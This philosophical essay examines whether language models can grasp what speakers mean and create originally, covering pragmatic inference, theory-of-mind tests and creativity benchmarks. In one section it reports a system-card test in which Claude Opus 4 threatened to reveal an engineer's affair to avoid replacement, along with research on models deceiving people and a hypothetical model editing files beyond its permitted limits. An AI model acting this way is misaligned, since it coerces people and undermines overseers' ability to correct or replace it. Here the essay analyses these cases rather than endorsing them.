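The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and α measures how rational the speaker is, meaning how strongly she favours the more helpful words. The full model also subtracts a cost for long or awkward wording, which this example ignores. Let α be 1. If Alex left some cookies, "all" is false, so she says "some". If he ate them all, "all" would lead the literal listener to the truth with probability 1 and "some" with probability 0.5. She is therefore twice as likely to say "all":

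| What happened | Probability of "some" | Probability of "all" |
|---|---|---|
| Alex ate some but not all | 1 | 0 |
| Alex ate all | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Finally, a real listener hears "some" and reasons backwards from the speaker's habits:

P(not all | "some") = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

Her belief that Alex left some cookies has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. If α were 2, it would be about 0.83, because a more rational speaker would be less likely to say "some" if he had eaten them all.

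The rise comes entirely from what the listener assumes about the speaker. If she thought the speaker always chose the least informative true remark, she would expect "some" in both worlds, and hearing it would leave her belief at 0.5. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) show in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* that the speaker's rule amounts to multiplying the truth, informativeness and economy of each possible remark, which correspond to rules Grice thought cooperative speakers follow. They also point out that prior beliefs can outweigh the inference. If the listener was already 90% sure that Alex had finished the packet, "some" would raise her belief in "not all" only from 0.1 to 0.25.

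What the speaker knows also matters. If she has looked in only one of two tins, her saying "some" is hardly evidence that Alex left any. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) built the speaker's knowledge into the model and found that its predictions fit people's judgements well in two experiments.

The basic model can't handle irony because, as *(RSA)^2* (2025) explains, it gives zero probability to any interpretation that contradicts the literal meaning. Under the model, someone who says "Lovely weather" in a storm could never mean that the weather is awful. To fix this, modellers must add assumptions about the speaker's motives or, as *(RSA)^2* proposes, about the rhetorical strategies she might be using. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that the literal listener has no clear role in Grice's account. If you offer Mary a coffee and her reply doesn't literally accept or refuse it, you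 work out what she means from your expectation that she will answer you, without needing to imagine someone who takes her literally. Degen treats the literal listener as a device for starting the calculation, which seems right.

A listener who knows what the words literally mean, and has a rough idea of what speakers are trying to do, can calculate the rest of what a speaker means. This is still an answer to the claim that behaviour could never reveal a speaker's meaning. A language model could acquire a rough idea of speakers' aims by learning how texts continue. For example, when a story says some of the guests had gone home, the next paragraph often mentions the guests who stayed.

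### Whether people are in a better position

People never see one another's intentions either, but they start with advantages that a language model lacks. Somebody who watches Ann shiver and look at an open window knows what it is like to be cold and what he would want in her place. Because they have similar bodies and are looking at the same window, he will often be right to assume that she wants the same thing. He can also close the window and see whether she is pleased.

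Her relief is also behaviour, so a determined sceptic could explain it away too. A shared life helps because it makes people's starting assumptions about one another roughly true, although nobody has proved them. Evolution and upbringing may have supplied many of these assumptions without anyone having to work them out.

The assumptions vary more than this suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and they note that people can change their minds about whether their own choices were rational. Assuming that others share your tastes also leads to mistakes when they don't. A man who hates parties may think a friend invited him only to be polite and hopes he will decline.

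Some kinds of understanding may require experience. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, even if she knows the word. Similarly, you plausibly need some idea of how grief feels to fully understand a grieving friend. A language model may have no such experience to draw on.

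But this supports a narrower conclusion than premise (3). The daughter can still understand what her mother means, and someone who has never been bereaved can understand "I can't face the funeral" well enough to offer to go along. Chen and colleagues also suggest that experience may be a cause of understanding rather than part of it. Having loved someone may be the only way to form an accurate idea of love, but on this view, a system that did form an equally accurate idea in another way would understand love too.

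Language models also have some advantages. A chatbot can ask its user what she meant, and its training text contains an enormous number of cases in which people said what they had meant, apologised for a misunderstanding or explained why they had lied. Armstrong and Mindermann's sceptic could suppose that all these explanations were perverse too. But a learner that assumes people usually explain themselves honestly has far more explanations to learn from than any child hears.

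### What a coherent understanding would require

If a system can in principle learn what people mean, we need a way to tell whether a particular system has. Chen and colleagues show why a test score isn't enough by imagining two systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past measurements and gets 83% of the questions right. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's laws as *d* = ½*gt*², but it ignores air resistance and gets only 76%. People who equate understanding with test performance will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, while those who care how a system reaches its answers will prefer EQUATION.

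Chen and colleagues call these ability-based and model-based accounts of understanding and don't choose between them. The two accounts agree in this case if we ask about a time that isn't in the table, because LOOK-UP then has no answer to return.

The same idea applies to a system that interprets "some" as "not all". If it understands the remark about the cookies, it should reach the same conclusion when someone rewords it, and it should apply the same reasoning to passengers on a delayed train. It should also answer correctly when asked what would change in different circumstances. If Alex had eaten everything, the speaker would probably have said "all". If she had looked in only one tin, we could have inferred less from her "some". A system that had only memorised a link between "some" and "not all" might pass the first two tests, but it would still infer "not all" even if she had looked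 in only one tin.

The answers should also be consistent with each other. Chen and colleagues mention a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, even though the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. Similarly, a system might interpret each remark in a conversation plausibly but attribute to the speaker beliefs that nobody could hold at the same time.

Researchers can also check for understanding by examining a model's inner workings. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding. At the lowest, a model connects different descriptions of one thing; at the next, it connects things into facts; and at the highest, it finds a principle that unifies many facts. Their main example of the lowest level is an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active for descriptions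 of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and was most strongly active only for that bridge. To test whether the feature affected what the model wrote, the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum. When someone then asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

At the highest level, Beckmann and Queloz point to *grokking*. For a long time, a model seems only to memorise its training examples, then it abruptly begins to solve new ones too. The model usually becomes simpler inside when this happens, and it looks as if LOOK-UP has turned into EQUATION.

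Having a feature for a bridge is far from understanding what somebody means. The equivalent would be an internal state that tracked what a speaker was trying to get across, whether she asked outright or hinted. It should change if the model learned that she had been misinformed, and altering it should alter the model's reply. But Beckmann and Queloz say that sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside crude shortcuts in the same network, so even a model with such a state might interpret one remark by working out what the speaker knows and another by matching a familiar phrase. We could not infer how it interpreted the second remark from how it interpreted the first.

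### Tests of false belief and irony

Psychologists have long tested children's understanding of other minds with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. To say where Sally will look for the marble, a child must realise that Sally falsely believes it is still in the basket. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 a modern version, in which Alice saves a file in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 answered that Alice would look where she had put it.

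The philosopher Justin Tiehen fairly summarises other such results, though he doubts that they show what they seem to. Michal Kosinski found that by June 2023 GPT-4 matched six-year-olds on a wider range of false-belief tasks. James Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best models did at least as well as people at recognising irony, such as a sarcastic "Nice job!", and on every other kind of task except recognising a faux pas. The researchers suspected that the models could recognise a faux pas but failed to show it. Winnie Street and colleagues tested statements of the form "I know that you believe that I want…", with up to six layers. At six layers, people got 82% right and GPT-4 got 93%.

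A high score could still come from something like LOOK-UP, since the story of Sally and Anne appears in many textbooks and web pages. Tomer Ullman therefore changed the stories slightly and found that GPT-3.5 did much worse. In one version, a bag has a misleading label but is transparent, so anyone can see what is inside. A system that follows the familiar plot will still say that the label fools people. Changing the stories this way reveals more than changing the names, because the right answer changes while most of the words stay the same.

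Ullman's finding is good evidence that GPT-3.5 relied on the usual form of the story, but weak evidence about later models. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) criticizes researchers for often testing one system and drawing conclusions about language models in general. Its example is Bender and Koller, who supported their claims about the octopus with output from GPT-2. The same caution applies to successes, since we cannot infer from GPT-4's score on six layers how well it handles a real conversation between people who misunderstand each other.

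Gvoždiak also doubts that tests designed for people suit language models. He cites work by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, who found that models do better when a task is common in their training text and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. A model could therefore fail an item because the right answer is an unusual sentence, which would hardly affect a person. The evidence from freer conversation is mixed. People often struggle to tell whether they are talking to a machine, but a 2025 study of debates in which people and models tried to reach agreement found marked differences between the two.

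He prefers probabilistic approaches such as the rational speech act model, partly because he thinks they are about optimising communication and not about truth. That contrast is too sharp, because truth is one of the three factors in the speaker's rule, and the speaker in the cookie example cannot say "all" when it is false. But he is right that a graded model allows a better test. Researchers can vary what the speaker knows by degrees and see whether the system's confidence changes as it should, instead of asking only whether it reads "some" as "not all".

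### Tiehen's causal argument

According to Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, no score on these tests would be enough. He leaves open whether language models have intentions of some kind. He denies that they can have intentions *about other minds*, which a speaker needs in order to mean something in Grice's sense. His argument has four steps:

1. Language models cannot learn or understand what causes what.
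2. Understanding minds requires a theory of what mental states cause and what causes them, such as that fear causes people to flee.
3. So language models do not understand minds.
4. Speaker meaning requires intentions about an audience's beliefs, so language models never mean anything by what they write.

For the first step, Tiehen relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that nobody can learn causes from correlations alone. For example, in church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836, the chance of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. Prayer might have caused the rain, but the economists who studied the records think droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. The correlation fits both explanations, but praying for rain tomorrow would help only if the first were true. A learner needs to start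 with some causal assumptions to choose between them, and Pearl thinks ordinary neural networks have none.

As with Ann's tea, the evidence fits several hypotheses, and choosing between them requires an additional assumption. The same limit applies, because people must also begin with causal assumptions that they did not get from correlations. The question is therefore whether training can give a model an equivalent. Tiehen mostly takes Pearl's negative answer for granted but acknowledges that some researchers are more optimistic.

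There are two good reasons to doubt that answer. First, the text a model learns from includes explanations of why the prayers didn't bring the rain, and reports of many experiments in which somebody changed one thing and watched its effect on another. People learn from books that smoking causes cancer without running the trials. Second, developers train some models by having them attempt tasks. A model that changes a line of code and then learns whether the program works is intervening in Pearl's sense, not merely observing. Tiehen could reply that the model learns only how the word "cause" is used with other words, but that claim would need its own argument, because a student with a textbook also learns from words.

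The second step assumes that people understand one another by using a causal theory. A rival view, simulation theory, holds that we understand other people by imagining ourselves in their place, using our own minds as a model of theirs. Tiehen sets this view aside and says that readers who prefer it can treat his conclusion as conditional on the causal view. If simulation theory is right, a language model's weakness with causes would not settle whether it can understand people, though a defender of Tiehen's conclusion could still ask whether it has anything to simulate a human mind with.

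Tiehen explains the test scores by pointing out that a language model has access to the word "pain", whereas a child cannot see pain itself. The sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain" names both the behaviour and the mental state behind it. A model could learn how such words go together and answer the questions without any theory of hidden causes. This is possible, but it doesn't obviously explain the story of the shared folder, which never says what Alice believes about the file. The model has to infer where she will look from what she saw. Researchers could study how it does this by finding an internal state that represents where Alice thinks the file is, separately from where it is, and altering that state to see whether the answer changes.

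Tiehen's last piece of evidence is how models behave outside tests. He argues that anything that understood minds would use that understanding all the time, by pleading, bargaining, lying or threatening to get what it wanted. He finds little sign of this. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him, but it did nothing further and had no clear goal. He says that regular lying or blackmail in pursuit of a goal would be far more convincing than any score on a false-belief test.

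The absence of threats was never strong evidence, since developers train chatbots to be honest and harmless, and most people who understand minds don't blackmail anyone either. Some of the evidence Tiehen asked for now exists. He mentions a 2024 paper by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues which, taken at face value, shows models trying to deceive people. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

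The testers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and it may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. But unlike Bing's outburst, the threat had a clear purpose, and it could work only by exploiting the engineer's fears. By Tiehen's own standard, this should count against his view, although one contrived scenario doesn't show regular behaviour. His argument doesn't establish that language models cannot understand minds, but it gives researchers better evidence to look for than another correct answer about Sally's beliefs.

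### Understanding an instruction and following it

The blackmail test also illustrates that someone can understand a person well and still not do what that person wants. A fraudster has to understand his victim. An employee who resents a new rule may follow it to the letter, knowing that this will defeat its purpose. People can also do what is wanted without understanding what was said, as when a tourist who speaks no Italian sees everyone else stand up and does the same.

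We can't tell how well a system understands its instructions just by checking whether it obeys them. Suppose a company tells a model to change only certain files while fixing a program, and the model changes others as well. It may have misunderstood the limits, understood them but pursued the task anyway, or lost track of them partway through a long piece of work.

An observer could learn more by describing the same action to the model in a separate conversation and asking whether the instructions allowed it. If the model reliably answered no, ignorance of the limits would be an unlikely explanation. The other explanations would remain open, because a person who knows a rule can break it on purpose or forget it at the crucial moment. As with Ann and her tea, the observer would still have to separate what an agent wants from the mistakes it makes. With a language model, she could also examine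 its internal workings to check whether the limit was still affecting its choices when the model crossed it.

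## Whether an objective description leaves out what makes human creation creative

A system could learn to tell what people mean and still be unable to create as they do. Premise (4) says that human creation springs from meaning and intention, while a machine only describes or recombines. People who stress the word "describes" usually have a shorter argument in mind:

- What makes human creation creative is subjective.
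- An objective description leaves out what is subjective.
- A machine has only objective descriptions to work from.
- So a machine cannot create as a person does.

### Three meanings of "subjective"

Searle (1998), in *How to study consciousness scientifically*, separates two meanings of "subjective". The pain in his lower back is subjective because it exists only as he experiences it, whereas a mountain would exist even if nobody experienced it. The claim that Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens is subjective in a different sense, because it is a matter of taste that no test could settle. Rembrandt's year of birth, 1606, is not subjective in either sense.

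Words can also be subjective because they express a particular person's point of view, including what matters to her. A widow's diary is subjective in this sense, but the coroner's report on her husband is not, even if both are accurate.

Searle adds that we can have objective knowledge of things that exist only as someone experiences them. For example, it is a fact that his back hurts, whatever anyone's opinion. An objective description, such as a doctor's notes on the pain, can therefore tell us a great deal about an experience, but it does not contain the experience itself.

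The claim that an objective description leaves out the subjective is most convincing when "subjective" refers to experience, and the argument is consistent only if the word keeps that meaning throughout. The opening claim is then a strong one, that creating depends on something that exists only as someone's experience. If "subjective" means a matter of taste, the opening claim is easy to accept but implies nothing about machines, because people can like a tune whatever produced it. If it means expressed from a point of view, the argument is wrong about what a machine has to work from, since much training text consists of people expressing their own points of view.

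### What a description leaves out

Thomas Nagel gave the classic argument about experience in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Many bats find their way by making high-pitched sounds and listening to the echoes. You could know everything about a bat's ears, brain and behaviour and still not know what it is like for the bat to perceive a moth. Imagining yourself hanging upside down in an attic doesn't help, because it shows you only what it would be like for *you* to live as a bat does. Nagel was confident that there was something he didn't know, and concluded that observing an animal from outside cannot capture everything about its mind.

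The same seems true of composers. A creature without hearing could study every note Bach wrote and still not know what it is like to hear a fugue. But Nagel suggested that we might develop concepts for explaining to someone blind from birth, at least in part, what it is like to see. His argument is also about what an observer can know, so it doesn't settle what someone who lacks an experience can create.

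According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008), the German philosopher argued in 1894 that explaining something takes only the intellect, while understanding it takes all the powers of the mind. We explain a landslide by finding the causal laws behind it. To understand why a man broke off his engagement, we also draw on what we know of hoping for something and fearing it.

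Dilthey had once hoped to explain creation too, and in 1887 he proposed three laws of how a poet's imagination transforms an image. The poet drops the parts that have no value for him, strengthens or weakens what remains, and completes the image from everything he has lived through. Dilthey soon backed away from purely psychological explanations because the laws were too schematic to capture what poets do.

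Dilthey never drew a sharp line between explaining and understanding, and he allowed that there might be causal laws of economic growth or even of literary development. His later work also supports the argument against machines less than the contrast suggests. From 1900 he held that introspection is not enough even for understanding ourselves, and that we have to interpret what people say, write and do. If we understand human life through human expressions, a language model at least starts from the right material. A defender of the argument can answer that Dilthey's interpreter also draws on her own life when she reads.

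The philosopher Charles Taylor took up Dilthey's idea in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*. He calls people self-interpreting animals, because how someone understands her situation is part of what the situation is for her. Suppose a woman learns from a novel to tell envy from resentment. She can now describe her feelings better, but Taylor thinks the feelings themselves may also change, and that we can't neatly separate this change from the better description. She can still deceive herself about what she feels. But even an accurate account of her may go out of date once she accepts it, because she will then see herself and act differently.

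Taylor extends the point to whole societies. In our society, people can negotiate, break off negotiations or bargain in bad faith. He reports that social life in the traditional Japanese village rested on consensus, and that the idea of separate parties bargaining had no place there. An observer who recorded only the villagers' sounds and movements would miss this, just as the film of the eyelid did not capture the wink. A description of the paint on a canvas can likewise leave out what the painter was doing.

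The philosopher Jonathan Lear, who reviewed Taylor's essays for the London Review of Books in 1985, agreed with much of this but not with Taylor's conclusion about science. One of Taylor's examples is shame, which depends on there being shameful situations, which in turn depend on there being creatures who can feel shame. Taylor infers that a science that sets human experience aside cannot account for shame. Lear replies that colours and our experience of them depend on each other in the same way, yet we can still explain colour vision by the light that objects reflect and the structure of our nervous system. Perhaps only those of us who know shame could fully understand an objective account of it, but that doesn't show that we can't have one.

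Even if a system that has never felt shame couldn't fully understand an account of shame, that alone wouldn't show that it couldn't write a good scene in which somebody is ashamed.

### Schoenberg and the community he belonged to

The philosopher Sean Kelly makes such an argument for the most radical kind of art in *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019). His example is the composer Arnold Schoenberg, who was conducting a concert in Vienna in 1913 when a riot broke out. Schoenberg's own music arranges the twelve notes of the scale so that none of them predominates. Film scores and jazz solos have since used his techniques, and Kelly says that he changed what people understand music to be.

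Kelly grants that programs had already written chorales that experts mistook for Bach's. He thinks we could easily build a program that modifies its own rules and makes music as different from ours as Schoenberg's was from what Vienna knew. But Schoenberg's listeners could also find in his music a vision of the world as it should be, spare, efficient and modern. Kelly thinks finding such a vision in a machine's music would be a mistake, like calling a monkey a great playwright because it accidentally typed out *Othello*. In effect, he requires an innovator to belong to the community whose standards are at stake.

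In his argument, "subjective" means a matter of taste. He allows that AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human Go players, is creative in an important sense, because it showed experts that opening moves they had dismissed could win. But in Go, a strategy is good if and only if it wins. AlphaGo changed people's opinions about how to win, but not about what counts as winning. Music has no such test, so a new standard exists only if people come to accept it.

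The monkey is a poor comparison because a trained system's successes are not flukes. Kelly also says that we can't accept an algorithm's output as a vision of human good, since algorithms are not moral agents, but this assumes much of what his argument was supposed to prove. He doesn't require artists to be aware that they are responding to their society's needs, as long as we can interpret their work that way. Listeners might find that a machine's strange music suited their lives and start to judge other music by it, which would change the standard whether or not the machine belonged to their community.

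Kelly could reply that something can cause a change without being its author. The French composer Olivier Messiaen filled his music with birdsong, and we credit him, not the blackbird, with the new idea of what music could be. This is a good reply if a machine only supplies sounds and people work out what they are good for. It is less convincing if the machine also defends its music against critics and revises it when they have a point. Kelly says that if a machine could persuade physicists of its ideas as well as Einstein did, we would have to treat it as we treat a human being. He doubts that any algorithm could do this, but his condition would let a machine qualify for that treatment by taking part in the argument.

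### Whether creating needs a life

Someone can take part in an argument without caring how it ends. In *Information and Data Will Never Deliver Creativity*, Hanne De Jaegher says she thinks machines lack this caring because they are not alive. She starts from a radio interview with the Dutch musician Eric de Jong, who played a Baroque song and then revealed that an AI system had made it. He called it "a kind of average" of all Baroque music and cheerfully concluded that human composers are much more generic than they think. He said we could now go back to making mistakes, like a mother who sings to her baby without worrying whether she can sing.

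De Jaegher thinks that connecting with each other is what matters to the mother and baby, and that mistakes are irrelevant to the mother. Living beings care about things in the first place because they have to keep themselves alive, by finding food and avoiding poison. Their other concerns build on this. When De Jaegher wants to walk in the forest more often, hiking boots and bear spray become relevant to her. An AI system has no such concerns, and in her view no real creativity can come from it.

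Her description of AI output as an average is misleading. Averaging a thousand songs note by note would produce a mess, whereas a generative model learns what tends to go together and produces a specific song. But her main point doesn't depend on this. Her account of how things come to matter to living beings is plausible, but it doesn't rule out that things could matter to a system in some other way. Being alive also can't be enough, since a bacterium takes in food and moves away from poison too.

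The lullaby is also a strange example of creativity, because the mother may be singing an old song badly and adding nothing new to it. Her singing is precious because of who is singing and to whom. De Jaegher gives a good reason to value it above a perfect recording, but that reason doesn't show that the singing is creative.

Caring might still help someone create by guiding what she keeps. A songwriter may throw away nine verses because only the tenth moves her. A language model chooses differently, but training on human ratings has shaped its choices, so it partly applies the standards of people who care about songs. Those standards are second-hand, but an apprentice also starts with standards learned from a teacher.

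### From describing to producing

Even if Nagel is right that no description can convey what it is like to lose a husband, that would prevent a machine from writing a good elegy only if writing one required such a description. Other human skills suggest that it does not. Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain how they stay upright, and a physicist who can explain it may still be unable to ride.

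Artists, like the cyclist, often can't describe how they do what they do. Kant says, in a passage from the University of Houston's *Kant ABQ Chapter 31 Key Selections*, that genius "cannot describe or indicate scientifically how it brings about its products". He thought anyone could learn what Newton set out in his physics, but nobody could learn to write inspired poetry. Gaut's ignorance principle also implies that a creator could not have fully described the work and how to make it before she started.

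Kant also says that genius produces things for which nobody can give a determinate rule. This doesn't rule out computers merely because they follow rules, since the rules a computer follows when it runs a language model are for multiplying and adding numbers, not for writing a good poem. Similarly, a poet's brain presumably obeys the laws of chemistry, which don't specify how to write a good poem.

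The objection that a machine still only simulates creating depends on what the machine is simulating. Searle remarked in his paper on the Chinese room that a computer simulation of a rainstorm won't leave us all drenched. But a simulated addition gives you the sum, and a simulated sonnet with the right lines and rhymes is a sonnet. Likewise, a language model asked for an elegy produces one, good or bad, and not a description of how people write them. Grief may well be like the storm, so that producing a mourner's words doesn't amount to mourning.

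The model has learned from more than descriptions. Its training text may include psychologists' studies of bereavement, but also poems, memoirs and messages in which bereaved people wrote about their own loss. Anyone learning to produce such writing would want examples of it more than studies about it, even if, as a defender can say, the model treats "I miss him" as one more string of tokens.

Human writers also describe things they haven't experienced. Stephen Crane had never seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*, a novel about a young soldier in the American Civil War. But he had presumably been frightened, while a language model may never have felt anything. Crane's novel shows that a writer can go well beyond his own experience, but not that he could write such a book with no experience at all. To find out whether a system can, we have to look at what it writes.

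### Two identical poems

Deng (2024), in *Original Creativity, Associative Creativity, and AI*, imagines a cat that walks across a keyboard and accidentally types the same poem a poet has written. She credits only the poet with original creativity, which she thinks requires both intention and felt experience. She considers felt experience unique, whereas anyone can copy the data an AI system uses. As an example, she says she could never again feel exactly what she felt when Oxford first admitted her.

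Unrepeatable experiences are too common to explain much, since even today's toothache is one. A language model is a harder case than the cat, whose success is a fluke. Suppose Helen's husband has died, and she writes a twelve-line poem whose speaker still puts out two cups every morning. On the same day, a stranger asks a language model for a poem about grief, and it independently produces the same twelve lines.

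The two poems have the same rhythm and the same image of the cups, and if Stone and Stojnić are right, their sentences also mean the same thing. Two readers who received the poems without knowing their origin would have no reason to respond differently, and either poem could be read aloud at a funeral. The standard definition of creativity doesn't distinguish them either, because it applies to the product, and the poems are equally new and good.

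But Helen was also telling people something about herself. Dilthey called utterances like hers expressions of lived experience, and said we should judge them as truthful or untruthful, not as true or false. If Helen felt mostly relief and wrote what she thought a widow ought to feel, her friends might feel misled when they found out. They couldn't discover the same thing about the model's poem unless the model had feelings to misreport. They can also ask Helen about the second cup. A model can answer questions about the poem, but it can't tell them what those mornings were like for it, because it never lived through them.

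Poets can invent details, so Helen may put out one cup and have made up the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dilthey thought that a lyric poet attributes the experience to an "ideal person", and that a work is great only if its content is "liberated from its creator". Someone who reads the poem to learn about grief in general may therefore not need to know about Helen. He might learn as much from the model's version, since the model learned from what many mourners wrote, although he couldn't trace any line back to one of them.

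Suppose a third writer, Rosa, who has never lost anyone close to her, writes the same poem for a greetings-card company. Rosa is the poem's author because she chose the cups, could have cut them, and can answer for the result. But she isn't writing from experience of widowhood, so a reader who took her poem as testimony would be mistaken, just as they would be with the model's poem. Whether the model is also an author in Rosa's sense depends on whether it has the necessary intentions, which is still disputed.

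Pictures can differ in the same way. A photograph of a flooded street and a computer-generated image might be identical in every pixel. Both would show equally well what a flood looks like, but only the photograph would be evidence that the street had flooded.

Helen has lost her husband, and better training would not give a language model that experience, so in one respect her poem differs in kind from the model's. More practice would not give Rosa that experience either, and nobody concludes that she is a worse or less original poet. The difference lies in how the poem came about and what a reader can learn from it about its author. Someone who gave Helen's friends a poem by the model and said it was hers would be deceiving them about Helen, however good the poem was.

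## Whether machine originality differs in kind from human originality

Rosa's poem was original because she thought of the two cups herself. Someone can accept that a language model might produce the same twelve lines and still deny that it thought of anything. They may say the model only carried out instructions or rearranged what other people had written. Either way, they think any originality in a machine's work comes from people, and that better training would not change this.

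### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The complaint that machines only follow instructions is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She thought such a machine might one day compose elaborate music. But she wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform.

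Alan Turing replied to Ada Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). If she meant that a machine can never do anything really new, he asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work didn't simply grow out of what they had been taught. If she meant that a machine can never surprise us, he said that machines often surprised him. He thought people overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. But a person can know all the rules of chess, for instance, without knowing whether White can force a win.

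Surprise is a low standard for originality, since the weather surprises us too. Turing's remark about teachers is more useful. Every artist and scientist has learned from others, so having done so can't by itself disqualify machines, though this doesn't show that machines originate anything.

Lovelace's wording also fits language models poorly, because they learn from examples and nobody writes them a procedure for each task. If a model settles a question that mathematicians have failed to answer for decades, it has done something that nobody knew how to order it to perform. A defender of Lovelace can answer that the model must have got its solution from patterns in what people wrote, but that is an objection to how the model learned rather than a claim that it can only do what we know how to order.

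### Creating within rules

Some people still object that a computer can't be creative because it follows rules at every step. Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the "Standard Objection" and argues that following rules doesn't prevent creativity. Artists often work under strict rules. The French writer Georges Perec, for example, wrote a novel without the letter *e*, which forced him to find ways of saying things that nobody else had needed.

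Thomson-Jones grants that AI systems produce genuinely new things and can appear to have agency, but she does not conclude that they are creative. She holds that production within rules is creative only if it involves agency, and that the rules of generative AI model some functions of agency without amounting to actual agency.

This brings back the intentional agency condition, and the rules themselves add nothing to the argument. A model that is not an agent fails the condition whether or not it follows rules. If a model is an agent, we need a further reason to think its rules are a greater obstacle to originality than Perec's were.

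### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The complaint about rearranging other people's work is harder to judge, because it depends on what kind of creativity we have in mind. Margaret Boden distinguished three:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a poet does when she compares an unopened letter to a held breath.
- Exploratory creativity works within an established way of thinking, which Boden called a conceptual space, and finds something there that nobody had noticed. A jazz musician may do this in a solo that keeps to a well-known style.
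- Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found that other geometries were possible.

Following patterns doesn't rule out the first kind, combination. A machine that only recombines still makes combinations, and some of them may be new and good. Following patterns doesn't obviously rule out exploration either, since a system that has learned how sonnets work, rather than only fixed phrases, can write sonnets that don't exist yet.

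Transformation is a better candidate for a difference in kind, because a system that continues existing patterns seems badly placed to break them. But even a random change can break a pattern, so the difficulty lies in knowing which changes will be fruitful. Dropping an assumption to see what follows is also a familiar method, with many examples in the mathematics that models learn from. So pattern-following would rule out transformation only if it also prevented a system from telling fruitful changes from pointless ones.

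Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed research published between January 2018 and June 2026. They judged that the output of current models is mainly combinational, with limited exploration and "negligible evidence of transformational creativity". They expect unoriginal work partly because training rewards a model for predicting likely words, and the most likely continuation is rarely the newest. This does push models towards the commonplace, but what is likely depends on what came before, and a correct proof is a likely continuation of a long and careful attempt at one.

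If only work that transforms its field counts as creative, most people are not creative either. Few novelists change what a novel can be, and few composers change music as Schoenberg did. Since most people don't meet this standard, it could hardly be what distinguishes human beings from machines.

Boden's other distinction, between what is new to its maker and what is new in history, affects how we test a model. If a model gives Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, we can't easily credit it with even a personal discovery, because it may have read the proof thousands of times. Open problems in mathematics provide better evidence of originality than most tests do, because it is easier to rule out copying when nobody had an answer. However, researchers have used open problems much less often than other tests.

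### Ten unrelated words

One popular test, the Divergent Association Task, asks people to name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program scores the list by representing each word as a series of numbers, based on which other words people use it with, and calculating how similar each pair of words is. The similarity is close to 1 for words that people use in much the same way and close to 0 for unrelated words. The distance between two words is 1 minus their similarity, and the score is 100 times the average distance.

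Suppose that somebody names just three words, "violin", "gravel" and "mercy", and that the similarities of the three pairs are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The distances are then 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7:

100 × (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7) / 3 = 80

The real test uses the first seven valid words, which make twenty-one pairs. Scores typically range from 50 to 100.

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025 on a creativity test. Each model took the test 500 times. Several models, including GPT-4 (2023), beat the human average, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than any model.

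Some people in the top half still scored lower than GPT-4 did when the researchers used a setting that makes its choice of words more random. With that setting, its average rose to 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, scored well below GPT-4 and put the word "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists.

### When random words win

You can do well on this test without being creative. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) gave it to fifteen models from 2022 to 2025, and also scored lists of nouns that a program drew at random from a large database of English words. They measured distances with a different language system, one that rare words distort less. No model at any setting scored higher than the random lists.

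Nakajima and colleagues also told the models to maximise their score on the Divergent Association Task, mentioning the task by name. Most models scored higher than they had with the usual instructions. The researchers call this a second approach with no creativity in it, since it aims directly at the score. That seems hasty, because a person who tries hard to get a good score may still be creative, so the random lists are stronger evidence.

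The test is still useful for people despite this result. People who score higher on it tend to score higher on other creativity tests, presumably because they find it hard to pick words at random and have to search their memories for ideas that are far apart. A machine can produce words that are far apart in meaning without any such search, so the same score may be much weaker evidence of creativity in a machine.

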